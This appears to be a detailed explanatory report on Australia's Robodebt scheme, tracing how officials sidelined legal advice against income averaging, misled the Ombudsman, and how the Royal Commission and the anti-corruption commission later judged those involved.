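Two of Holmes's recommendations deal directly with frontline staff. In 13.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme calls for "genuine and receptive consultation" with them when Services Australia designs and introduces new programs. In 13.2, it calls for better ways for staff to give feedback in an open environment, and for managers to have constructive processes for reviewing and responding to it. In a related recommendation, 23.6, it calls for senior executives to spend some time in frontline roles.

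The first of these might have made a difference. Officers at the Brisbane briefing saw the problem as soon as they heard the plan, and consulting them in 2014 would have taken little effort. The second is weaker, because Taylor did get responses. The help desk wrote back, the secretary rang her, and two officials spent a couple of hours with her. Recommendation 13.2 does not specify who must investigate a claim that a rule is producing false debts, or whether the debts should stop in the meantime. Russell Ayres, an academic who worked at DSS until 2016, has suggested bringing junior employees into meetings of senior leaders, which might make it harder for officials to align themselves too closely with a minister.

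Services Australia told the commission that it had already begun to improve. It cited leadership sessions, training on how to escalate problems, internal procedures for making and resolving complaints, and less use of labour hire. Holmes thought these steps "may go some way" towards preventing a repetition. In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, fully or in principle, and promised to put people back at the centre of human services.

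In her lawsuit, which was before the Federal Court in July 2026, Blake alleges that when she told a director she planned to testify, he warned her that she could lose her job if she was not telling the truth. She says that after she gave evidence, managers checked more of her work than usual, and that when she asked a team leader about it, he said he had "just been told to". She stopped working in May 2023. She says that a superior later rang her about the commission's final report and warned that a breach of the code of conduct could lead to dismissal.

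The court has not yet decided whether any of this happened as Blake describes. The events largely predate the government's response to Holmes's report, so they are poor evidence of how Services Australia has treated its staff since. Blake's lawyers at the Human Rights Law Centre want stronger legal protection for public servants who give evidence to royal commissions, which recommendations 13.1 and 13.2 would not provide.

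## Why did legal advice not stop the scheme?

Colleen Taylor did not know in 2017 that averaging lacked a legal basis, but officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS) had said so in writing in November 2014, before Cabinet saw the proposal. In early 2015, Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services overcame their objection by telling DSS that the plan no longer involved averaging. Cabinet then approved a proposal that did not mention averaging. The legal question came up again in 2017 and 2018, when both departments already had a large program to defend.

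### What DHS thought the law allowed

The DHS managers who designed the scheme believed that the law allowed it. In June 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote in a minute that legislation was "not a barrier", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). He relied on section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act, which he read as permitting averaging. He thought the obstacle was departmental policy, which treated averaging as a last resort. A colleague who, like Ryman, worked outside the legal division reviewed the Act that October and agreed.

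One DHS lawyer, John Barnett, did raise concerns in July 2014 about the accuracy of the debt figures. He suggested that DHS tell people about a possible debt without naming an amount. Ryman thought this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Under Barnett's proposal, DHS would still have used the average as a reason to make enquiries, which was lawful, but would not have raised a debt when nobody replied.

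In December the compliance branch drafted a Cabinet proposal that openly described "income smoothing", the department's usual term for averaging. An accompanying paper recorded that smoothing increased debts by 13.06 per cent. On the draft's checklist, staff answered that someone had assessed the legal risk and that the proposal required no legislation. The NACC found no evidence that they had consulted any DHS lawyer about either document.

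### The DSS advice of late 2014

DHS had described the idea to DSS at meetings in October. Catherine Halbert, a senior DSS manager, later testified that she had found it risible. Mark Jones, who worked on debt policy, said it was so bad that it made him want to swear. Neither showed their reaction to DHS. On 31 October Jones began asking his own colleagues for advice.

The first answer came a week later from David Mason, an acting director in the branch responsible for means testing. He started from the rule that employment income counts in the fortnight in which a person earns it. An average over a longer period does not follow that rule, so a debt calculated from it could be wrong in law. Mason could not see how an official could validly decide the amount of such a debt, or how DSS would defend it before a tribunal or court when DHS had the power to ask employers for the real figures. He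 concluded that DSS could not let any averaged debt "reach a tribunal", and that DHS would have to investigate fully whenever someone asked for a review.

Mason was a policy official, so Jones still needed a lawyer's opinion. His request went to Anne Pulford, a principal legal officer, who passed it to Simon Jordan. On 18 December Jordan replied in one sentence that a debt based on smoothing "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". SBS reports that Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, told the Royal Commission the advice was "black and white" and as definitive as he had ever seen. That description fits Mason's email better than Jordan's sentence, which left room for dispute.

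Murray Kimber, the manager of Jones's branch, had told colleagues on 12 November that DSS would take the idea "off the table" and tell DHS once the final legal advice arrived. The advice arrived a week before Christmas, but nobody told DHS.

### DHS hears the objection

Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December. Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, briefed him a week later, and he asked for options to strengthen the integrity of welfare payments. Withnell put averaging in the draft reply, with an estimate of A$1.2 billion in gross savings and debt.

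On 8 January 2015 Ryman sent the department's lawyers three questions about the planned process. The third was whether DHS could automatically apply the result if a recipient did not respond. Belinda Lewis answered all three on 14 January, but Ryman had not asked whether averaging was lawful, and Lewis did not discuss it. According to SBS, DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 without explicitly asking that question.

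On 22 January, Michelle Poel, who worked with Ryman, drafted an email asking Lewis whether she knew of any impediment to applying averaged income to a person's record. She sent the draft to Ryman to check. Twelve minutes later he told her to hold off, because he thought they were "very safe" on the policy advice they already had.

Ryman knew by then that DSS disagreed. On the afternoon of 20 January, Halbert had sent DHS written comments on the draft brief. In them, DSS warned that existing policy and legislation did not support the proposal, and said its lawyers had confirmed that the calculation did not accord with social security law.

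According to SBS, Lisa Keeling, a DSS lawyer who later reviewed the matter, found no evidence that DSS had shared its advice with DHS before the program began. LSJ reports that Holmes also found no evidence that DSS passed on the November 2014 advice at the time, though she noted that DSS later raised its concerns with DHS explicitly. The original emails may well have stayed inside DSS, but DHS managers had the emails' conclusion in writing from 20 January.

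Ryman answered that no legislation stated how to calculate a debt. He asked his colleagues to review his comments: "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" Tenille Collins replied that she did not think there was. His argument did not address DSS's point that, under the fortnightly income test, an official cannot work out a debt without knowing what the person earned each fortnight.

Andrew Whitecross, a DSS manager, explained this to Withnell by telephone on 22 January. He said an average could help identify a discrepancy, but only for someone who had been on benefit for the whole period. DHS would still have to find out what the person had earned each fortnight. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this, but replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect such evidence and would not reach A$1.2 billion if it left out small discrepancies and people who had been on benefit for only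 part of the period. After the call, Whitecross expected to hear no more of the proposal.

### The February minute

That afternoon Withnell sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a new version of the attachment describing the proposal. He had removed every reference to smoothing and legislative change.

DSS tried to put the legal warning back. Kimber had meanwhile pointed out that Parliament might not be able to apply a change in the law to past years, which were all the proposal covered. Whitecross called this problem "pretty fatal". Golightly complained to Halbert about how forcefully DSS had expressed its objections, and Whitecross pared back the wording. Withnell then suggested that DHS either change "would" to "may" or present the need for legislation as DSS's opinion, and Golightly preferred the second option.

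The final minute went to Morrison on 12 February and contained two different messages about the law. On page 2, DHS told him that the work "could be undertaken under existing arrangements" but that policy and legislative changes would strengthen it. On page 10, DHS reported DSS's advice that the initiative needed legislative change. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, authorising DHS to develop the proposals and agreeing that it should keep working with DSS on possible changes to the law.

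By then, ministers and officials were looking for ways to avoid legislating. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, had spoken to Golightly on 2 February, and in her notes of the call she asked what they could do without legislation. Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary responsible for social security, testified that Golightly told her in late February that Morrison wanted to proceed without changing the law. Wilson consulted Kimber and gave Golightly the department's "bottom line" that DHS could not change how it calculated income without legislation. Golightly has since died, so the account of this exchange depends on Wilson.

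### What Withnell told DSS

On 27 February Withnell and his colleague Scott Britton met Kimber and Paul McBride, another senior DSS manager, at DSS. Withnell said that under a revised proposal, DHS would use new data and software to digitise the existing manual process and would not change how it assessed income. He later admitted telling them that the revised version would not use averaging to calculate debts, and McBride confirmed that he had. Britton did not remember Withnell saying this and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the proposal. The NACC concluded that Withnell had given the assurance, in those words or in substance.

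After the two men returned to their office, Withnell had Ryman rewrite the Cabinet proposal. Ryman deleted a passage explaining that DHS would spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment. He replaced it with a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" or how overpayments are calculated. He also marked on the checklist that no legislation was needed. The new version was ready by 1.37 pm.

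The scheme itself had not changed. On 24 April, a month after Cabinet approved it, a member of the project team asked a DHS policy director, Emma Kate McGuirk, to support a process in which staff would spread the employer's total evenly across all fortnights if the recipient did not respond. He acknowledged that DHS normally did this only as a last resort and proposed to do it "upfront". McGuirk agreed, provided that recipients could first declare their income for each fortnight and that averaging remained the last resort. But the new process counted averaging as a "last resort" once the recipient had not answered, even if officers had not asked the employer.

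The NACC found that Withnell had intentionally misled the DSS officers and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It did not find that he meant to mislead Cabinet. His own admission is strong evidence of what he told DSS, whereas an intention to deceive ministers would have to be inferred. Others also worked on the proposal before it reached Cabinet. Golightly, Campbell and Payne dealt with later drafts, DSS included it in its Budget submission, and the Department of Finance wrote the summary that ministers used. But DSS was the body most likely to insist on a legal warning in the Cabinet papers, so misleading its officers made it much more likely that Cabinet would receive none.

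### The warnings of March 2015

Withnell's assurance did not satisfy everyone at DSS. Anthony Barford, a policy manager there, objected that the new draft's checklist answer on legislation did not match his understanding. On 4 March David Hertzberg, a DSS lawyer, advised that the package as a whole would clearly need "at least some legislative amendments", depending on the details. Kimber emailed Britton the next day to say that the proposal had to indicate this. Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not add the warning. A DSS official had sent a similar message for Ryman on 3 March, but the DHS budget team took three days to pass it on.

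The NACC suggests that Britton and Ryman may have ignored the warnings because they were confident that no amendment was necessary. It also considers whether they misread advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm. On 6 March a DHS budget officer passed on the firm's view that the proposal's spending needed no authorising legislation. Legal authority to spend money on a program is separate from legal authority to calculate debts in a particular way, and Ryman testified that he had understood the difference.

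Wilson had not seen the new legal advice. She testified that she and Kimber had discussed the proposal in early March, and that the promise of no change to how income was assessed led her to believe DHS had dropped averaging. Kimber could not recall the conversation. On 20 March Barford listed the legislative changes that the package might need, and included none for the averaging measure. Ryman, at DHS, took the list to mean that DSS no longer thought the measure required legislation.

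When the Cabinet committee met on 25 March, the measure was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. Ministers had been sitting for four to six hours at a time for weeks. They worked from the Department of Finance's summary and paid little attention to the attached proposals. Finance opposed the measure, according to an email McBride sent the day before, while the Prime Minister's department supported it. Neither the proposal nor the ministers' talking points mentioned averaging. The committee approved the scheme on the basis that it required no change to the law, although Morrison had signed a minute five weeks earlier containing DSS's advice that the law had to change.

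### "As a last resort": the advice of January 2017

DSS reconsidered whether averaging was lawful in January 2017, when the press was widely reporting false debts and the Ombudsman had begun to investigate. A DSS lawyer advised that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. Holmes found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. DSS later combined the 2017 advice with the 2014 advice in a single document for the Ombudsman.

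The advice had no legal basis. The term "last resort" came from the department's guidelines. The Act did not allow officials to substitute an average for fortnightly earnings even after other enquiries had failed, because a failed enquiry provided no evidence of what someone had earned.

Even if the advice had been correct, it would not have covered Robodebt, because DHS no longer asked employers first. Anyone at DSS who relied on the advice had to assume that DHS was still making the old enquiries. The Canberra Times reports that Allyson Essex, a DSS branch manager, told the Royal Commission she had believed DHS had to exhaust every other option before averaging.

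Lawyers at DHS had doubts too. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel, told the inquiry he had raised concerns in 2017 and had wanted advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, but nothing came of it. Holmes described the departmental advice on averaging as "about as lame as you can get".

Justin Greggory KC, the senior barrister assisting Holmes, offered one explanation for this timidity. He argued that DHS lawyers knew the secretary would shout them down if they contradicted her, and that anyone giving advice there "had to be prepared to resign", according to Brendan Reidy, a lawyer who wrote about the inquiry for the Queensland Law Society. Holmes also spoke at the hearings of a "certain passivity" among the lawyers, according to The New Daily (2023).

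### The draft of August 2018

DSS finally sought advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, in 2018 because of a case before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In a draft dated 14 August 2018, the firm advised that DHS could not lawfully use annual tax data to calculate average fortnightly earnings and issue debt notices automatically. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists the draft among its exhibits.

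Essex raised this with a DSS deputy secretary. "We've gotten advice that says it's not legal," she recalled telling him. He answered that it was "really clear that it's legal". He had outside advice to the contrary, and the DSS advice from the previous year did not support such a confident answer.

Pulford, who had handled the first request for legal advice in 2014, gave evidence that there was an offer to rework the draft subtly, according to InQueensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear, just forget* (2022). DSS paid the bill and never had the advice finalised. The New Daily's *Top lawyer admits ‘uncertainty’ of robodebt legality* (2023) reports that Paul Menzies-McVey, a former chief counsel of DSS, later acknowledged that there had been concern, while the scheme was running, that it might be unlawful.

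DSS also kept the draft from DHS, which was still raising the debts. According to Lawyers Weekly, Holmes concluded that disclosure in August 2018 should have led DHS to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, sooner. DHS waited another year to consult him, then took six weeks to share his unfavourable answer with DSS.

Campbell had led DHS, the department that built the scheme. By this time she was secretary of DSS, which held the Clayton Utz draft, although she said she did not learn of the draft until November 2019. During 2018 her successor at DHS, Renée Leon, asked the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, several times for advice on complaints that the scheme was unlawful. Holmes found that Musolino overstated the arguments in the scheme's favour. If DSS had sent Leon the draft, she could have checked Musolino's advice against it.

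### Where the two inquiries disagree

Holmes put her most serious findings about individuals in a sealed chapter, which became public nearly two and a half years after her report, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. She could refer someone to the NACC if her information might raise a corruption issue, even without proof of corruption.

The NACC had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the conduct had occurred. It also followed *Briginshaw*, a 1938 case under which serious allegations need stronger evidence, and which Terry Carney had cited against the debts. It heard evidence in private from the six people Holmes had referred and 33 other witnesses. Its question was narrower than Holmes's, because a public servant can give bad advice, or fail to correct a misleading document, without acting corruptly.

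| Person | Holmes's findings in the sealed chapter | The NACC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | He knew that the Cabinet proposal concealed averaging and DSS's objection, helped to write it, and did nothing to inform Cabinet. | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading DSS officers |
| Kathryn Campbell | She was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee. In January 2017 she stopped work on a request for legal advice to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful. | No corrupt conduct |
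| Annette Musolino | She dishonestly held back advice in 2017 because executives did not want it, and dishonestly overstated the legal case to Leon in 2018. | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | He understood that the proposal used averaging and that DSS had warned against it. Holmes raised for consideration whether he knew it would mislead Cabinet, or dishonestly avoided asking. | No corrupt conduct |

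The evidence against Campbell on the 2015 proposal starts with the drafts she received. In mid-January Golightly sent her a version that explained income smoothing and warned that it might need legislation. In March she received one that said there would be no change in how DHS assessed income. A careful reader who remembered the first draft could have noticed that the warning was gone. But the two were nearly eight weeks and several drafts apart, and Golightly was handling the discussions with DSS. In 2025 the NACC asked Campbell whether Golightly had told her that DSS no longer thought legislation was necessary. She did not recall being told this. Her answer does not settle how much she knew, but it means she cannot point to such an assurance to explain why the warning disappeared. The NACC could not establish whether she attended the Cabinet committee's meeting.

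Holmes's finding about January 2017 depends on Campbell's purpose, since a secretary could stop a request for legal advice for reasons other than concealment. The case against Musolino depends even more on her state of mind. Holmes found that Musolino had told Leon about a legal principle she knew did not exist. But a lawyer who sincerely misjudges the law can give the same advice as one who is lying about it, so it is hard to tell which happened without evidence of what Musolino believed. The NACC's conclusion does not mean that her advice was correct.

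Holmes read the February minute to Morrison to mean that averaging was being considered and would need legislation. She found that he then did nothing to ensure the departments prepared the legislative changes he had agreed they should develop. She also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him DHS had an established practice of averaging when people did not respond.

Two points in the NACC's account favour Morrison. By February, DHS had removed averaging from the description of the proposal, so he had to infer it from what remained. He also testified that ministers on the committee concentrated on the Finance summaries, and the NACC accepted that they had to trust what officials gave them. But Morrison had read more than the summary. He had signed a minute that recorded DSS's advice on the need for legislation, and when the proposal came back without that need, he had reason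 to ask what had changed. If he had asked, officials might have told him, as Withnell had told DSS, that averaging was no longer part of the plan.

Officials can be blamed for the failure of the advice without proof that they were dishonest. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) assigns major responsibility to the heads of the legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. He also blames senior officials who maintained that the scheme followed a long-standing lawful practice but never pressed for independent advice. His judgement fits the events of 2017 and 2018 well, but fits early 2015 less well, because DSS officials did pass on their doubts then and Withnell gave them a false reason to stop.

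### Keeping advice in draft

Pulford testified that DSS routinely obtained outside legal advice in draft. A draft allows the client to correct a fact or clarify a question before the lawyers finalise their advice. But if the client never asks for the final version, officials can treat the question as still open, even though the lawyers have answered it and the department has paid them.

Holmes's recommendations 19.5, for DSS, and 19.6, for Services Australia, would require each department to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it decided not to. The deadline for the Clayton Utz draft would have been mid-November 2018, a year before the government stopped raising debts solely on averages. A deputy secretary convinced that averaging was legal could still have refused to finalise the advice, but he would have had to explain in writing why he disagreed with the lawyers.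 Under recommendation 19.13, the two departments' agreement would also require them to disclose legal advice to each other where their work overlaps, so Leon would have received the draft.

Three other recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern Budget proposals. Recommendation 15.1 would require each proposal to state whether it needs legislation to operate lawfully, separately from whether the spending needs authorisation. This would prevent anyone from treating the Government Solicitor's advice of March 2015 as an answer to both questions. Recommendation 15.2 would require departments to attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs legislation when they circulate it to ministers and other agencies. Recommendation 15.3 would also require them to state whether the Government Solicitor has reviewed any such advice and agrees with it.

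The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented Holmes's recommendations on the Budget process, and thought they should be enough to prevent similar conduct. Recommendation 15.2 would have made Withnell's deception harder, because Jordan's advice on smoothing would have been attached to a proposal that no longer mentioned smoothing, and a reader could have asked why. But DHS could have answered that the advice concerned an earlier version. Lawyers can advise only on the scheme officials describe to them, and the Government Solicitor would have reviewed the same description. Attached advice also helps only if somebody reads it, and the ministers who approved Robodebt worked from the summary.

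## Why did outside review fail, and what ended the scheme?

DSS officials had recorded their doubts about averaging in 2014, and several outside bodies later had the chance to raise the same doubts. The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT1) repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, and DHS kept using it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the whole online program in 2017 but did not say whether averaging was lawful; DSS had misled his office when it asked about this. The scheme ended in November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid took the government to the Federal Court.

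| Body | What it could examine | What it could make the government do | What it did about averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAT1 | One person's debt, with all the evidence | Cancel or recalculate that debt | Rejected it as proof of a debt in a series of cases |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | The whole program, including internal documents | Nothing, as it could only recommend | Asked DHS to explain it better to recipients |
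| Privacy regulator | How agencies handled personal information | Change its handling of data, but not its debt calculations | Did not stop it |
| Federal Court | Whether a decision was lawful | Obey a public and binding order | Declared in one case that it could not establish the debt |

### The tribunal's rulings

A recipient who disputed a debt could ask DHS for an internal review and then appeal to AAT1. A tribunal member reviewed the case from scratch and could cancel the debt or send it back to DHS for recalculation. The ruling bound DHS only in that case. AAT1 did not publish its welfare decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not read them. Either side could appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the case would become public.

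Terry Carney, the law professor who argued in 2018 that averages could not prove a debt, had already reached that conclusion as an AAT1 member. On 8 March 2017 he decided the case of a woman whom DHS was pursuing for A$7,452. She said she had not worked for parts of the debt period. DHS argued that it could average her income because she had not kept her payslips, but it had gathered no evidence itself. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which quotes the ruling, Carney held that an average was "too slight a basis" for a debt and could at most raise enough doubt to justify further enquiries. He sent the case back to DHS, which could still recover a debt if it found proper evidence of one.

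DHS lawyers read the rulings the department lost and advised whether to appeal. One of them, Aaron Baril, summarised Carney's reasoning accurately on 24 March. He then ticked two boxes on a form, recording that the ruling contained no error of law and that the case involved no important legal or policy principle. These two answers seem incompatible, because if Carney was right that an average could not establish a debt, tens of thousands of other debts were in doubt. DHS later wrote in a summary of the case that the second tier "would not decide differently", so the department's lawyers expected to lose an appeal.

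Other members reached similar conclusions. On 15 March one found that a recipient had no debt and suggested that averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act. Another wrote that DHS's calculation produced "most unlikely and improbable fortnightly earnings". When that ruling reached the appeals branch, an official, Darren Zogopoulos, warned that leaving it unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box". Elizabeth Bundy, who managed appeals for DHS, alerted deputy secretary Malisa Golightly, who was about to meet the minister.

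Bundy had not heard of Carney's ruling until a colleague sent it to her on 27 March. She assumed that it concerned a debt from the manual program, and replied that they needed to escalate the case. Her team was tracking only rulings about OCI, the online version. DHS had averaged income in both programs, so sorting the rulings by program hid how often the tribunal was rejecting the method. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), however, reports that she told the Royal Commission in 2023 that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. That ruling was probably Carney's.

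By 19 April the tribunal had overturned ten OCI decisions. It may have decided some of them on new evidence from the recipient rather than on the law. Bundy made this distinction when she wrote to the department's lawyers that "if we aren't appealing then we are accepting the decision is correct", so DHS had to deal with whatever it had done wrong unless the recipient had new evidence.

DHS complied with the rulings in individual cases but kept averaging other people's income. In September 2017 Carney ruled against the department again, over debts of A$9,342 that staff had raised by hand against a man in October 2015. DHS recalculated the debts and refunded what he had overpaid. The ruling reached Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, in February 2018, after the man had claimed compensation and said he would talk to the media. In March, lawyers in her division drafted advice for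 her that averaging was defensible and reasonable.

DHS had no duty to appeal against decisions it thought correct, but by accepting them one at a time, it avoided a public ruling that it would have had to apply to everyone. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports Holmes's findings that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning" and that the lack of appeals shielded DSS from bad publicity.

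In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, a Labor minister attacking his opponents, told Parliament that AAT rulings had questioned the legal basis for averaging since 2016 and that successive coalition governments had "effectively neutered" the tribunal. The tribunal's weakness in this case was that its rulings had no effect beyond the individual case, so DHS could ignore them even though tribunal members had identified the problem early.

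### Recommendations 20.1 to 20.5

Most of Holmes's recommendations about the tribunal concern what departments do with its rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme calls for systems to identify significant cases and bring them to senior officials, including the secretary of DSS (recommendations 20.1 and 20.3). It also calls for better training for the lawyers who advise on appeals, including on their obligation to give due regard to the tribunal's decisions (recommendation 20.2). Baril's form suggests that this training was necessary.

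A system for alerting managers would have added less, because Golightly and Musolino had both heard about the rulings by the end of March 2017 and neither stopped averaging. Recommendation 20.4 is more promising because it does not rely on the department that lost the case. It calls for the AAT's replacement to publish first-tier welfare decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or affect policy. If such decisions had been published during Robodebt, recipients could have quoted Carney's ruling in their own appeals, and journalists could have counted how often DHS lost.

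Recommendation 20.5 is to restore the Administrative Review Council, an independent body that had overseen the administrative review system. Crikey describes the coalition's treatment of the council as part of a wider attack on the tribunal's independence. The council had published a report on automated decisions in 2004, long before Robodebt, and Glenn used it as one of the sources for judging OCI.

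### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Ombudsman's office can investigate a whole program on its own initiative, as well as individual debts. It can question officials and compel an agency to produce documents. After investigating, it can only make recommendations, so its influence depends largely on what it says in public.

According to Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, his office received 241 complaints about OCI debts between November 2016 and January 2017. His staff visited DHS in January, and on 30 January Louise Macleod, a senior official in his office, sent the department an outline of the planned report for comment. Investigators often do this so that an agency can correct factual mistakes. But Michael Robinson, a DHS official, told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He explained that the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and could often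 paste in the department's wording.

Jonathan Hutson, a senior DHS executive, hoped to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He objected even to words such as "improve", because they implied that the system had faults. Golightly thought the Ombudsman's staff had relied on newspapers and wanted DHS to challenge them strongly. She, Hutson and others worked on the department's response until the early hours of 3 February. It is unclear how much of their wording survived, but Glenn did criticise the department's planning, letters and service in the final report.

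DHS also supplied legal advice, but it dealt with the online process and did not address averaging. The Ombudsman's staff noticed that the advice assumed a person would make each decision and did not cover a fully automated process. Six years later, the Royal Commission showed Macleod emails warning that the scheme might be unlawful. DHS had not given her these emails, and she said this showed that its officials "weren't participating in good faith", according to The New Daily's *Department withheld robodebt advice Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023).

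DHS did hand over one damaging document on 20 January, the February 2015 minute to Scott Morrison, which had DSS's warning about legislation on its tenth page. The Ombudsman's office therefore had good reason to ask DSS about its advice.

### How DSS misled the Ombudsman

Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary responsible for social security, and Catherine Halbert, a senior manager, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. Holmes found that neither mentioned the 2014 legal advice against averaging. The day before the meeting, Wilson had learned from DHS that it was averaging income "as a last resort". She testified that this surprised her because she thought DHS had accepted her department's objections. DSS then obtained the more favourable advice of 24 January.

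Macleod made her first request to DSS on 19 February. She asked what authority there was for averaging, and for any legal advice on it, whether from the past or about OCI. Robert Hurman, a DSS policy official, planned to send only the new advice. Anne Pulford, the lawyer who had written it, found the 2014 advice and told him that it also fell within the request. Hurman disagreed, but gave way when Pulford's manager supported her. At 11 am on 23 February he circulated a draft reply with both pieces of advice attached.

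At 3.35 that afternoon, Halbert's assistant sent Wilson a version containing only the 2017 advice. Wilson answered, "Thanks – fine to go", and DSS sent it to Macleod at 4.21 pm. The emails do not show who removed the older advice. But Pulford wrote five days later that she understood the decision to remove it had come from "Deputy Secretary level", and Wilson admitted to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had probably left it out.

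The omission did not hide the issue from Macleod, because she had the 2015 minute. In a second request on 24 February, she quoted its tenth page and asked DSS for the advice behind it. Hurman drafted an explanation, admitting it was "unclear" whether DSS had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or DHS had later changed it. Halbert thought both had happened. She wrote that "DHS took on our concerns and adjusted the process" and that DSS had come to understand the revised process better. A colleague rewrote the draft to match her account, removing the admission of uncertainty. Wilson's only correction was to replace "smoothing" with "apportioning".

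On 1 March DSS sent Macleod this explanation and both pieces of advice. The Ombudsman's office now had the 2014 advice, but DSS had told it that the advice concerned a different proposal. DSS did not send the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that this was false. Holmes found that Wilson and Halbert had deliberately withheld them.

DSS had dropped its objection in 2015 after Mark Withnell's false assurance about averaging. If DSS had told Macleod this, her obvious next question would have been why DHS was now averaging income. DSS's explanation avoided that question by presenting averaging as an issue the departments had discussed and resolved.

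### Wilson and Halbert

The NACC found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It relied on her omission of the 2014 advice from the first reply and on three statements in the second that she knew to be misleading:

- DHS had revised how it would use averaging after DSS raised concerns.
- DSS had therefore dropped its view that the scheme needed legislation.
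- The 2014 advice was about a proposal different from OCI.

The NACC did not refer her to prosecutors because a criminal court could not use the evidence she had given it. It thought that without her admissions, a jury could reasonably doubt that she had removed the advice or known that the statements were misleading.

Holmes had made much the same finding about Halbert, but the NACC concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Halbert had not worked on the proposal from February 2015 until December 2016, when DSS moved responsibility for compliance policy to her group. Over Christmas she tried to find out why the department had changed its position. She and her colleague Emma Kate McGuirk found the 2014 advice, but no record explaining the change. She rang Paul McBride during his holiday, but he said he did not remember. Murray Kimber, who was also on leave, searched his old emails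 and reported that DHS had promised not to change how it assessed income.

Halbert can still be criticised for stating as fact something that Hurman had presented as uncertain. But the information Kimber gave her could have led her to believe it, and she offered to discuss it with the Ombudsman's office. Wilson had less excuse for getting the history wrong, having taken part in the 2015 discussions.

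Holmes's recommendations would make such replies harder to send. Recommendation 21.1 would legally require public servants to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and would make agency heads responsible for their department's cooperation. Recommendation 21.2 would give the Ombudsman a power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's. Under 21.4, the Ombudsman would keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation.

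Recommendation 21.3 best fits the events of February 2017 because it would put an agency's legal division in charge of overseeing its replies to the Ombudsman. Pulford and her manager had correctly told Hurman that both pieces of advice fell within the request, but also that the final decision was up to the policy area. The NACC reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on responding to the Ombudsman.

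### What the April 2017 report said about the law

Glenn published his report on 10 April 2017, and later accounts of its legal conclusions differ. The NACC writes that Glenn, as Ombudsman, determined that OCI was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements. The New Daily says only that he stopped short of declaring averaging unlawful, which is closer to what he wrote.

The first description is based on a sentence in which Glenn considered that the program's business rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". He was discussing whether the program could handle different kinds of income once a recipient had entered the right figures. He did not say that DHS could lawfully use an average when those figures were missing.

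In a separate discussion of averaging, Glenn noted that the tax office's annual totals normally lacked the detail that the fortnightly income test required, and he quoted the warnings in the department's own guidelines. This evidence pointed to the legal problem, but he drew no conclusion from it. Instead, he said that DHS should research the risk of overcharging people more thoroughly.

He raised a legal doubt about the 10 per cent penalty, writing that only the courts could decide whether DHS had left enough room to consider a person's excuse when it automated the penalty. He could have made a similar comment about the debts themselves.

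Glenn's office had drafted a passage on legality, but he left it out. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, Holmes found that he took none of the steps open to him to have the question resolved, and that he should have included the draft text anyway. Recommendation 21.5 points to one such step, using the Ombudsman's powers to refer questions to the tribunal or recommend that an agency do so. Holmes wanted those powers to carry over to the tribunal's replacement.

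DSS's deception explains part of this failure. DSS had also supplied its legal advice on condition that the Ombudsman not mention it in any report. But by March Glenn's office had both the 2014 advice and the minute saying that the law had to change. It also knew that DHS averaged income without first asking employers. Without quoting any confidential advice, Glenn could have written that the legality of averaging was unresolved.

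### How the government used the report

Glenn made eight recommendations but did not recommend that DHS stop averaging. In two of them, he recommended that DHS explain the practice to recipients, in its letters and on screen. The others covered the penalty, help with collecting evidence, communication with customers and staff, support for vulnerable people, and an evaluation before DHS expanded the program. Both departments agreed to all eight, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017).

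The department's minister, Alan Tudge, responded on Twitter the same day. In the post, reproduced in Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink’s “Deficient” Robo-Debt System* (2017), he said that the report "shows system calculates debt accurately" and that its recommendations were about usability. But Glenn was satisfied only that the debts were accurate on the information DHS had at the time, and he warned that missing information could change the amount. DHS's information was nearly always incomplete for people who had not replied.

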